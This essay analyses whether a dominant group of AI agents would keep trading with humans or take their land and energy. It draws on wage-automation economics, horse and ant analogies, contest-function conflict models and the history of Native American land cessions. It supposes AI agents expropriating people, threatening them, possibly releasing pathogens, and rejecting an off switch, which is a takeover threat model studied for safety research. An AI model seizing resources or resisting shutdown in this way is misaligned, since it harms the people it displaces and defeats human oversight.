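In *Life after work*, published on the website of their company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off even as their wages collapse, because they will have income from other sources, including investments. This would require the agents to keep paying people for what they own.

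Trammell and Korinek, reviewing this literature, find that automating all work would greatly speed up growth and shrink workers' share of income. Wages could rise or fall, depending on how important natural resources are, whether doubling all inputs would more than double output or less than double it, and which technologies improve fastest. Tools that make workers more productive raise wages. But if machines that work alone improve much faster, investors may move their money out of those tools, leaving workers with fewer of them.

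The working paper *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that wages first rise and then fall as automation reduces labour's share of income. It estimates that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are still in the rising phase, and that labour's falling share accounts for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These estimates are encouraging for the next stretch of automation but provide little evidence about agents that can do everything. In a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek also expects wages to benefit from automation until it reaches a threshold, and then to collapse suddenly.

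### Could the agents make a better partner?

Agents might get rid of people even while human work pays for itself. The AI researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy point out that the case for agents keeping people around to trade with assumes the agents would not or could not replace them with better trading partners that they create. People already do something similar when they clear a forest to build homes for more people.

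Suppose AI agents would use 60 kWh to do a day of human work themselves, but can buy that work with goods that take 2 kWh to make. The land that grows the worker's food could instead give the agents 48 kWh a day. If they took the land, they would gain 48 kWh and save the 2 kWh used to make the goods, but they would use 60 kWh to do the work. They would lose 10 kWh a day, so trading is better for them.

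Now suppose the agents design a machine that does the same work using 8 kWh a day, while the worker stays as productive as before and does nothing to provoke them. Taking the land would still bring in 48 kWh a day and save 2, so after powering the machine the agents would gain 42 kWh a day. If removing the worker and building the machine took 21,000 kWh, they would recover that energy in 500 days.

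If the agents can build replacements for human workers, they lose by ending trade only what people provided beyond what the replacements can. A person with rare skills may therefore be safe only until the agents can automate those skills.

The agents could also end up worse off if they replaced people with new AIs as trading partners. People are by definition weaker than a dominant group, while a capable AI with its own goals might demand a better price or become a rival. The agents could avoid this by building simple machines without goals, but only for work that such machines can do.

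Agents could build a machine that is a better trading partner than a human worker and still trade with the worker if, for example, the machine can run on power from a desert that nobody farms. They have a reason to clear people away only if the machine and people need the same scarce resource, or if the land people use is worth more to the agents than trade with those people.

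## What do the comparisons with horses and ants show?

People stopped keeping working horses because the animals' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. In 1910, about 27 per cent of American harvested cropland fed 24 million horses and mules, according to the Historical Statistics of the United States. *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode, reports that the number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. It fell below 3 million by 1960 as engines replaced them. The cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people.

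For most of the industrial age, though, new technology had been good for horses. Britain had just over a million horses in 1811 and more than 3 million in 1901, according to the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*. The forum essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as it could pull in a cart, and people shipped far more as transport got cheaper. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

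Engines then became small enough to fit in a van or a tractor. A British census counted about 1.9 million horses in 1924 and 1.2 million in 1934, the Ashburton Guardian reported in *Fewer Horses* (1935). Farms in Great Britain had 1,137,000 working horses in 1910 and 5,000 in 1979, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard).

Most of the American animals did not go to slaughter, at least at first. As the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising one, breeders cut back, and by about 1930 they produced only half the foals needed to maintain the population. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of affection. In 1940, slaughterhouses took only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. That share had reached 49 per cent by 1956, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), and most of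 the meat went into dog and cat food.

Breeders decided how many foals to raise, so the horse population could shrink without many animals starving. The human population would not shrink in the same way, because nobody breeds people for work. If wages fell below subsistence and people had nothing else to live on, those already alive would go hungry.

### Who first compared workers to horses?

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of the horse to warn of what machines might do to workers, and he repeated the warning in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent. Unemployment then fell, and median wages did not collapse. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* says that most economists now scoff at the comparison because of these failed predictions. But anyone who predicted in 1830 that the working horse would disappear would also have looked foolish for the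 next 70 years. Machines have raised wages for two centuries, which is good evidence about machines that resemble the railway but much weaker evidence about a machine that can do all the work people do.

The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain's working horses could all have kept their jobs if their pay had fallen far enough, but that such low pay would not have covered their feed. The economist John Horton calls this "the parable of the horse". In a 2015 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked whether humans would lose their work as horses had. They pointed out that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote.

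### Why didn't comparative advantage save the horse?

In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

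Suppose a farmer has a horse and a tractor and needs to plough 3 acres a day. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can plough the other two in 40 per cent of the day and haul 30 ton-miles in the rest. Without the horse, the tractor spends 60 per cent of the day ploughing and hauls only 20 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, worth $1 if each earns 10 cents. If the farmer spends $1.20 a day on the horse's feed and care, he is better off without it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

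The machines that replaced horses also made their feed cheaper. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't make up for the fall in the value of a horse's work. The explanation suggested in the discussion below the essay is that feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Horses also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time, none of which the tractor made much cheaper. Historical figures support this. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government estimate that in 1944 tractors saved American farmers 940 million hours of field work and another 760 million hours of looking after animals.

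AI might lower the price of more things than tractors did, including houses and medicine, which would help people more than cheap hay helped horses. But it could not increase the supply of land for houses and wheat, and the ceiling on wages would remain.

### What can people do that horses couldn't?

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did. The first is that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task, so if an AI that could do the work of ten programmers were a perfect substitute for people, it could also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks engines came close to being perfect substitutes for horses because they were about a hundred times better at everything. The relative strengths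 of AI and people vary more from task to task, so each can specialise.

The history doesn't fit this very well. Early tractors could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops, and farmers had no general-purpose tractor that could do both until the Farmall of 1924. In 1940, 53 per cent of American farms in a census sample still had horses or mules and no tractor. In the ploughing example, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at one job and ten times as good at the other, so they are not perfect substitutes, but the farmer still gets rid of the horse. A reader's comment on Tabarrok's argument, *What about the horses*, notes that horses still have many abilities that engines lack.

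A few special abilities may not bring in enough to live on. Csorba found that about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them for fewer than ten days that year. To cover its keep for the year, an animal that works only ten days has to earn more than a month's keep on each day it works.

Tabarrok's second reason is stronger. A horse cannot drive a tractor, but a farmer can, and farmers still earn a living from cheap food because machines let them grow so much more of it. People also learn new trades. This helps only if tools that people use improve fast enough compared with machines that need no operator. A simple model in the discussion of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts a number on "fast enough". Investors can buy equipment for workers or machines that work alone, and they choose whichever pays better. If equipment accounts for a third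 of what workers and their equipment produce together, then

*wage growth = 1.5 × (improvement in workers' tools − ⅓ × improvement in machines that work alone),*

with everything measured in per cent a year. If machines that work alone improve by 10 per cent a year, workers' tools have to improve by 3.3 per cent a year just to keep wages level. If they improve by only 1.5 per cent, wages fall by about 2.7 per cent a year and halve in roughly 25 years. Nobody knows what the real rates would be, but people can use better tools and still lose ground.

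Tabarrok's third reason is that people will own the AIs and spend much of the extra income on things other people make. The economist Albrecht (2026) develops this argument in *You are not a horse*. He writes that demand for human labour would vanish only if no spending went to human workers anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose AI does all the work in 85 per cent of the economy, and labour accounts for at least 30 per cent of the value of the rest, such as care for the elderly, surgery and live performance. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 per cent of all income.

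Whether they could live on that depends on the size of the economy. If labour gets about 60 per cent of income today and the economy grows twentyfold, 4.5 per cent of the new total is one and a half times what workers earn now. If the economy only doubles, their income falls by 85 per cent. Albrecht admits that 4.5 per cent would be no utopia, but his test for the horse outcome is too strict because it requires demand to fall to zero, which did not happen even to horses. Olmstead and Rhode note that the United States still had 5.3 million horses in 1999, nearly all for recreation.

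His argument also depends on who the buyers are. He cites experiments in which knowing that others could not buy the same artwork raised its value to buyers by 44 per cent if a person had made it, but by only 21 per cent if an AI had. The buyers were human. As with live concerts, their preference would help people trade with a dominant group of agents only if the agents shared it.

### Which differences depend on the stronger side?

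Horses could not own property, bargain, vote or buy the engines that replaced them, whereas people can do all of these things. But a share certificate is worth something only if whoever runs the company honours it, and a vote matters only if the losers give up power. Against a dominant group of agents, people would still be able to learn a trade, because that ability doesn't depend on anyone else recognising it. They would keep their property, votes and contracts only if the agents respected them or were forced to.

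The theory of comparative advantage predicts gains from trade only for parties that are free to refuse a deal. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not leave, so *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* concludes that the theory does not apply to them and probably would not apply to people facing a superintelligence.

This is right about the gains from trade. The farmer in the ploughing example still uses opportunity costs to decide which jobs to give the horse, as the dictator of England does with the Portuguese. But the horse has no claim to what its work produces.

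A mature farm horse needed the crops from about three acres. If horses had owned those acres and farmers had respected their ownership, a horse with no work could have kept eating. It might even have lived better by renting out an acre. The same would be true of people who lost their jobs to AI but kept enough land and energy to support themselves. Losing paid work was fatal to the horse economy because horses had nothing else, so for people, keeping what they already own could matter more than whether anyone will hire them.

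A stronger party's values can also protect a weaker one. In the discussion of *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a reader jokes that, to a horse, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. Amish farmers could buy tractors, but most choose not to for religious reasons, so their horses still have work. People would not get similar protection from AI agents whose goals left no such place for them.

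### Why don't people trade with ants?

People who expect a powerful AI to ignore or kill humans often say that "we don't trade with ants". The saying implies that humans are so much stronger and cleverer that ants have nothing to offer. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thinks this is wrong about ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) lists jobs that ants could do for people. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to cracks, look for leaks inside walls and drive other insects off crops.

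Grace also estimates what the ants would charge. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which costs about $3 if the food is sugar. She allows $5 to make the job attractive. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal carcass at about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh perhaps 50 grams, so the ants could keep the floor clean for $5 a day. Five dollars would pay a human cleaner for less than nine minutes at the $35 an hour she gives.

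The numbers are rough, but the point about force is good. A person can kill ants and take their crumbs, but killing them won't get a pipe cleaned. Grace argues that people don't hire ants because people can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, and because ants may not be able to remember a promise. AI agents and people could talk to each other, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would be absent between them.

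Communication matters less than she suggests. Her own list mentions that farmers have used ants to control pests since about AD 400. The farmers didn't have to explain the job, because the ants already hunted pests for food. Communication matters for jobs that ants would not otherwise do.

Grace acknowledges a bigger difference, which is that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. She thinks people could end up less useful to AI than ants would be to people if ants could talk. But she points out that AI might become very powerful before it can do every human job, which would leave people with niche work for a while.

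Niche work, like any rare skill, is safe only until someone automates it. Suppose the cafeteria's owner can buy a $300 robot vacuum cleaner that lasts three years. It costs about 27 cents a day plus electricity, so however well the ants can talk, they lose the job at $5.

### Would being able to talk be enough?

Agents that can communicate with people can threaten them as well as trade with them. One of the messages Grace would like to send to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you". Ants that understood it would be better off than ants that got no warning. But if AI agents said the same thing to a farmer, and the farmer left, the agents would have taken the field without paying for it, which is still expropriation, though with less bloodshed. Agents strong enough to dictate terms could also force people to work for food and shelter, as people did with horses. Forced workers need watching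 and have reasons to do the job badly, so agents might still prefer to pay for work that takes care or initiative. They would have less reason to pay for simple work that is easy to check.

Talking to a much slower partner also takes up an agent's time. Suppose an agent would need 60 minutes of chip time to do a task itself, but could instead hire a person at a wage that takes 5 minutes to provide. Explaining the task takes 10 minutes and checking it takes another 10. One time in five, the person gets it wrong and the agent has to do the task anyway, which adds an average of 12 minutes. Hiring the person therefore takes 37 minutes in total and saves 23.

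If the agent becomes ten times faster at everything, including explaining and checking, every time shrinks tenfold and the agent still saves 2.3 minutes by hiring a person. But if it becomes ten times faster only at the task, it can do the work in 6 minutes, while explaining the work to a person takes 10. The person loses the job without having become any worse at it. Whether the agent keeps hiring people therefore depends on whether the time it spends dealing with them falls as quickly as the time it needs to do the work alone.

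Waiting for people to reply need not be much of a drawback to dealing with them. To an agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, an hour's wait is like six weeks, but it can work on something else in the meantime or leave the conversation to a smaller, cheaper AI. Delay is a bigger problem when other work can't go ahead without the answer, which could happen more often as AI replaces more people. One reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* observes that a job that is mainly talking to colleagues gets harder when 99 per cent of them are AIs, even if the person is as clever as before. Horses had a similar problem once cities rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse.

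Grace replies that useful deals don't require the weaker side to understand everything the stronger side does. Monkeys at a temple in Bali steal tourists' glasses and return them for food, a trade that takes very little shared vocabulary. The tourists hand over food because that is easier than chasing a monkey.

Some exchanges need no conversation. People feed the microbes in their gut, and the microbes break down fibre that people cannot digest. This exchange evolved without either side agreeing to it, and it has lasted even though a person is far more powerful than a bacterium. So a large gap in ability doesn't by itself make the weaker party useless.

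People keep their gut microbes because they cannot easily do without them. AI systems now depend on people in much the same way, since people run the power stations and chip factories. A dominant group of AI systems that could run these itself would no longer need people, and might treat them more as a doctor treats bacteria that have become a nuisance. The microbes also have no say in whether people keep them, and people could replace them if engineers made a pill that digested fibre better.

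The fate of the horse shows that workers with a comparative advantage can still fail to earn enough to live on, but it is a single case and doesn't establish how likely the same outcome is for people, or when it might happen. Grace's ants show that the weak can have something worth buying, but not that people would have anything a dominant group couldn't make more cheaply itself. Neither animal could make it hard for others to take what they wanted. Horses did not own the fields that fed them, and ants can do little to a builder who wants their soil. People, however, start out with nearly everything the agents would want, and could destroy much of it in a fight.

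## When does taking pay better than trading?

The more productive AI agents are, the more they could do with what people hold, so a wider productivity gap makes taking more tempting. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes this argument in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, an AI gets 500 times as much as a human from the same energy. He calculates that trying to seize the human's energy can be worthwhile even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, or one in a thousand if failure also ends trade.

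When a failed attempt ends trade but brings no further punishment, the general rule is

*lowest chance worth taking = value of trade with people ÷ value of their resources in the agents' own use.*

Armstrong adds that the AI would accept even worse odds if it became more efficient or if history lasted longer. He is right about efficiency. If his AI needed a tenth of the energy for both goods, each swap would save it 1 joule instead of 10, while the human would still use 10,000 joules, so the break-even chance would fall to one in ten thousand. But a longer history justifies worse odds only if trade resumes after a failed attempt. Otherwise, extra years raise the value of the energy and the value of trade by the same proportion, so the break-even chance stays the same.

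He also considers why strong countries don't constantly invade weak ones. Few countries are better than others at everything, and most of a country's value lies in its infrastructure and people, which an invader would have to rebuild or win over. Governments also dislike risk and have to persuade their own elites and voters. A dominant group might have none of these problems if it consisted of copies with the same goals and wanted land and energy rather than skilled workers.

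### How do weapons affect the odds?

Armstrong treats the chance of success as given. Economists who study conflict make it depend on how each side divides its resources between producing goods and making weapons. They describe the result with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning for any combination of arms. The most common one, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, is

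*A's chance of winning = A's arms^m ÷ (A's arms^m + B's arms^m).*

The number *m* measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. If A has 30 weapons and B has 10, A wins 75 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 90 per cent when it is 2 and 96 per cent when it is 3. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a relationship from real conflicts, so these models are better at showing which factors matter than at predicting who would win.

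Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, found that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Suppose one side has 100 units of resources and the other has 50. Each unit can make one weapon or one unit of goods, the winner takes all the goods, and *m* is 1. Both sides then do best by making 37.5 weapons, which takes three-quarters of the poorer side's resources and three-eighths of the richer side's. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 75 units of goods, so each can expect 37.5. The poorer side started with a third of the resources and can expect half of the goods, although both sides would have been better off if their property had been secure.

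Being less productive can help in the same way. Suppose both sides have 60 units, but the first can turn a unit into 4 units of goods and the second into only 1. Either can turn a unit into one weapon, so the first side gives up 4 units of goods for each weapon and the second gives up 1. The first makes 25 weapons and the second makes 50, so the second wins two times in three and can expect 100 units of goods, while the first can expect 50. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that in general, other things being equal, a side has less power the more its resources are worth in production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why kings and knights lived better than the people who fed them.

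This is comparative advantage again, with fighting as one of the goods. The less productive side wins more often because the other side is four times better at producing but no better at making weapons. If the more productive side could also make 4 weapons from each unit, it would just be the richer side and would win about 55 per cent of the time. A dominant group is by definition better at both producing and fighting, so people could not rely on being relatively good at fighting.

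The poorer side might still gain from being poor, but only within limits. In the first example, the two sides arm equally only if the poorer one has more than a third as much as the richer one. Below that, the poorer side runs out of resources to turn into weapons. In the table, one side has 100 units and the other has 10, so the poorer side starts with 9 per cent of the total and spends everything it has on arms.

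| | Richer side's weapons | Poorer side's chance of winning | Goods the poorer side can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1 | 23 | 30% | 23 |
| *m* = 3 | 22 | 9% | 7 |
| *m* = 5 | 18 | 5% | 4 |
| *m* = 1, but each of the richer side's weapons counts as 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 1 |

When *m* is 1, the poorer side can expect more than twice what it started with. As *m* rises, this advantage disappears, which matches Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. In the last row, which is the closest to a contest with a dominant group, the richer side needs to spend only about 1 per cent of its resources to win 99 per cent of the time.

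Under the formula above, a side without weapons loses everything to an opponent with even one, so giving up never makes more sense than fighting. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' arms rather than their ratio. Giving up could then make sense, because an unarmed side can keep something if the winner has to find and collect the spoils and may get tired or distracted. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 on arms, and the second spends nothing but keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. People who surrendered to a dominant group of AI agents might keep something for the same reason, but probably less, since agents with cheap robots and good sensors could collect what they wanted more easily.

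### What happens if the strongest always wins?

As *m* grows without limit, the larger force wins every time. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) assume similar certainty in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*. Their economy is a "jungle" like the one in Gans's model, and taking uses up no resources because nobody resists when they are sure to lose. The strongest party therefore takes the goods it likes best, the second strongest chooses from the rest, and so on.

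Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under standard assumptions the outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. An efficient outcome isn't necessarily good for the weak. If there are ten fields and the strongest party wants all ten, giving them all to that party is efficient.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, the weak get something only because each party can consume a limited amount. If the strongest party can use only six of ten fields, the others share the remaining four. Without such limits, Piccione and Rubinstein note, the strongest would get everything. They defend the limits on the grounds that people can eat only so much, but this wouldn't apply to an AI that could always use more electricity to search for prime numbers. Gans also assumed limited consumption when he argued that a powerful AI might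 leave resources for others.

A stronger party can also combine force with trade. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) models a stronger party that can threaten a weaker one and then trade with it. The paper concludes that the pure jungle outcome, in which the stronger party simply takes what it wants, rarely describes where the two end up. A strong party might, for example, seize an orchard and then swap some of the apples for fish. So if dominant AI agents traded with people, that would not prove they had left people's property alone.

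### Why not settle instead?

Real wars, unlike fights in the jungle, destroy lives and wealth. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that because of these losses and the risk of fighting, there is almost always a deal that both sides would prefer. If two countries are about to fight over a province and know that war would ruin a fifth of it, they could divide the other four-fifths according to their chances of winning and share the fifth they saved.

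Barnett, who expects wages to eventually fall below subsistence, applies this reasoning to AI and is much more hopeful about the outcome. He argues that because trying to take over the world is risky and war wastes resources, agents with different goals from people would usually do better to compromise. They could earn money and buy what they wanted, and they might value a legal system that also protected people. He doesn't think peace is certain. In an exchange with a critic, he put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent, assuming that AI transforms the economy this century.

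A settlement can avoid a war without leaving people much, however. Suppose people hold resources worth 100 to a dominant group. The agents have a 99.9 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost them 1. A war is then worth 99.9 − 1 = 98.9 to them, so they will accept nothing less. People can keep at most 1.1. They may have to accept even less, because their own chance of victory is worth only 0.1 before they count their dead. In general,

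*most that people can keep = their chance of winning × value of the resources + agents' cost of fighting + value of any trade that war would end.*

If people's work were worth 5 to the agents and a war would end it, people could keep up to 6.1. If the agents would also lose 20 from fighting instead of 1, people could keep up to 25.1. Barnett is right that the losses from war favour compromise, but people benefit most from this when the agents are not yet strong enough to win with small losses.

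In a published reply, Barnett's critic made a similar objection to his suggestion that people might live well on a very small share of the world's resources. This could be true eventually, since 0.01 per cent of an economy that had grown ten thousandfold would equal today's whole economy, but people would have to survive until then. The critic points out that even at the population density of Bangladesh, the present population would need over 5 per cent of the world's land, and farming already uses 44 per cent of habitable land. The critic adds that the agents might want the Earth's resources most at the beginning, when they were still building power stations and spacecraft and any delay would slow all their later growth.

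People may not be able to demand more by threatening to destroy what the agents want. The critic doubts that even the world's entire nuclear arsenal could do enough damage once the agents had spread out, whereas the agents could easily poison people's water or release a pathogen. People would also struggle to make the threat convincing, because carrying it out would destroy land and power stations they need themselves.

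The damage a war would do can vary, but most models treat it as fixed. *The Costs of Conflict* objects that this makes a fist fight as destructive as an exchange of missiles. If heavier weapons do more damage, people could keep more by arming themselves, even if they were still almost certain to lose. Raising the agents' expected losses from a war from 1 to 10 would let people keep up to 10.1 instead of 1.1.

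### Why might a settlement fail?

Two sides can go to war even when a settlement would be better for both. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that this is especially likely between humans and AI. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power and sets aside dramatically stronger ones, because they would lose so little by fighting that they would have as little need to bargain as people stepping on an anthill. His reasons therefore apply best to the period before the agents become dominant.

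The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose a war over resources worth 100 would destroy 20 of that value. If the agents think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, they expect 72 from a war and will not settle for less. If people think they have a 50 per cent chance, they will want at least 40. The two demands add up to 112, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. An AI's score on a test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff, and people might refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

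If a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units of resources at stake, a deal becomes impossible only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent. If it would destroy only 1, the limit is just over 101 per cent. Less destructive wars are therefore easier to start by mistake. These figures count only damage to the resources. People would also lose lives, which gives them a reason to accept less than their estimated chances would suggest.

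The agents might show people how strong they were, as Barnett's critic suggests. But a convincing demonstration could itself do serious harm, and it might reveal a weakness that people could exploit.

Even if both sides agreed on the odds, people might not trust the agents to keep their word. Suppose the disputed resources yield 100 a year for ten years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. People have a 60 per cent chance of winning this year but only 10 per cent from next year, because the agents are improving. If people fight now, they can expect 0.6 × 800 = 480. If people wait, the agents could expect 72 a year from a later war, so people can't count on keeping more than 28 a year. Even if the agents gave them everything this year, peace would bring people only 100 + 9 × 28 = 352, which is less than they could expect from fighting now.

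People would then do better to attack, although an equal split that lasted would be better for both sides. Each would get 500 over the ten years, compared with 480 for people and 320 for the agents if they fought now. The agents could promise this split, but next year they would have a strong reason to break the promise. Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war for this reason. Goldstein expects AI to cause such shifts because more data and computing power make it more capable, sometimes suddenly, and because AI may help improve itself. The agents might also expect people to attack and decide to strike first.

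Some deals would change the balance of power between the two sides. Goldstein's examples are an off switch and a right for AIs to improve themselves. Agents that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people who let agents improve themselves would face a stronger opponent.

A side that cares more about later years may be more willing to fight now, Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out, because a victory may change the two sides' positions for good. *Fighting Against the Odds* finds that when the winner of one struggle gets an advantage in the next, contests can become fiercer as the two sides become less equal. Fighting can also be better than a settlement that each side has to guard with weapons, and Chang and Luo (2017) derive the conditions under which it is in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*. For example, if the agents spent 2 units a year guarding a settlement,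 and one war costing 30 units would make guards unnecessary, the war would pay for itself after 15 years.

Goldstein's last reason concerns how far a war would spread. Human armies sometimes limit wars without a formal agreement, for example by stopping at a coastline or sparing each other's cities. These limits work partly because both sides have something similar to protect. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so it isn't clear what they would get in return for sparing human ones. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, which would create a border that both sides could recognise.

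One LessWrong reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that either humans or AIs would act as a single party. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. The objection about humans is harder to answer, because one government might accept a settlement that another government or an armed group would break.

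Agents might be able to make more reliable promises than states can. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AIs could retrain themselves to follow an agreement, and that others could check this with tools for examining how an AI works. This would help people only if they could understand the results and be sure the agents would not retrain themselves again later. Barnett's critic mentions a cruder guarantee, a device that would automatically destroy resources if the agents broke the deal. To protect a share worth 20 against agents who were nearly certain to win, the device would have to be able to inflict losses of about 20 on them and keep working while they looked for ways to disable it.

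## What does the history of conquest show?

Conquerors who planned to run plantations or collect taxes needed the local people as workers, while settlers who wanted only the land, to farm it themselves, might have had no use for the people already there. A dominant group that could do all human work would be in the settlers' position.

### Why did settlers usually buy land?

By the twentieth century, the United States had paid about $800 million for Native American land, according to the Independent Institute. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why settlers sometimes negotiated for land and sometimes fought for it. Like Fearon's account of war, their model implies there is usually a price both sides would prefer to fighting. The stronger the settlers are, the lower that price can be. War becomes likely when one side misjudges the other, when a tribe's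 leaders cannot hold their warriors to a bargain, or when the people who want the land can make others pay for the war.

Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* recounts that treaties with Native American tribes were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. According to a summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, battles outnumbered treaties in the three decades after 1840, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties stopped. Part of the reason is that Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871, as American Indian magazine's *1871* notes, so the lack of treaties after that date is poor evidence that settlers had lost interest in buying land.

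Settlers in North America had good reason to avoid war with Native Americans in the early years. The legal scholar Kades reports in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that King Philip's War of the 1670s destroyed or damaged more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress to keep the peace, even though he saw no value in Native Americans' work. He argued that war could win nothing but "the Soil they live on", which would cost less to buy.

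Kades thinks "raid" and "trade" are the wrong categories because American negotiators mixed payment with bribes, bluffs and threats. He illustrates this with a game in which peace is worth a combined 10 to the two sides. Each cell shows the United States' payoff first and the tribe's second.

| | Tribe bargains hard | Tribe is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| United States bargains hard | 2 and 0 (war) | 9 and 1 |
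| United States is conciliatory | 3 and 7 | 5 and 5 |

The United States would win a war but get only 2 from it, so it would rather accept 3 than fight. If the tribe convinced the Americans that it would not back down, it might keep 7. But if the Americans convinced the tribe that they would fight, the tribe would settle for 1. Both outcomes are peaceful and would appear in the records as a treaty.

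The number of treaties is a poor measure of how well the weaker side did. The Cherokee lost their land in the Southeast under an 1835 treaty that their principal chief rejected, and American soldiers then forced them west. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the price of Native American land. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) also links the treaties to the gap in power, which he places in the 1820s. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the colonial powers had negotiated because they could not defeat the tribes, but after 1812 land became a buyer's market and officials often obtained consent by fraud or duress.

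American law lowered the price further. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from Native Americans. Suppose two settlers each valued a valley at 60 and its owners would sell it for 20. Bidding between the settlers would push the price towards 60, while a single buyer could offer little more than 20. AI agents that bought land from people as a single party could save money in the same way.

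Disease weakened the tribes much more than battle did. Kades cites an estimate that the native population of New England fell from 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 in 1675. Settlers' farms also drove away game, which made the surrounding land less valuable to the people who hunted there. The tribes could therefore expect to gain less by fighting and had less to lose by selling, so the colonists could get land for less.

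### What difference did an army make?

Before the United States had a large standing army, settlers who wanted to take land often had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Anderson and McChesney argue that an army encouraged war because it let settlers pass the cost on to taxpayers.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to some settlers, and the tribe that owns it will fight rather than accept less than 30. The settlers have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost their side 40. If they have to pay for the war themselves, they can expect 80 − 40 = 40 from fighting, but 70 from buying the land for 30. If taxpayers cover 35 of the cost, the settlers can expect 80 − 5 = 75 from fighting, so they ask for the army. The war still costs the country 40, but most of the people who pay for it get none of the land.

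The timing fits this argument only loosely. Reason's summary dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative emphasises its growth after the Civil War. By then the frontier had also reached the Great Plains, where many peoples followed the bison herds and had less clearly defined claims to land, which made land harder to buy with or without an army. The rise in battles is consistent with Anderson and McChesney's model but cannot show how much of the rise the army caused.

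Settlers could farm land without its former owners' cooperation, so they held back mainly because of what they would lose in a war. The same reasoning applies directly to agents that need no human labour, and suggests that they might buy land while people could still do them serious damage, then offer worse terms as that danger shrank. Agents that fought with cheap robots would have even less reason to hold back than settlers with an army behind them, because nobody on the agents' side would lose much.

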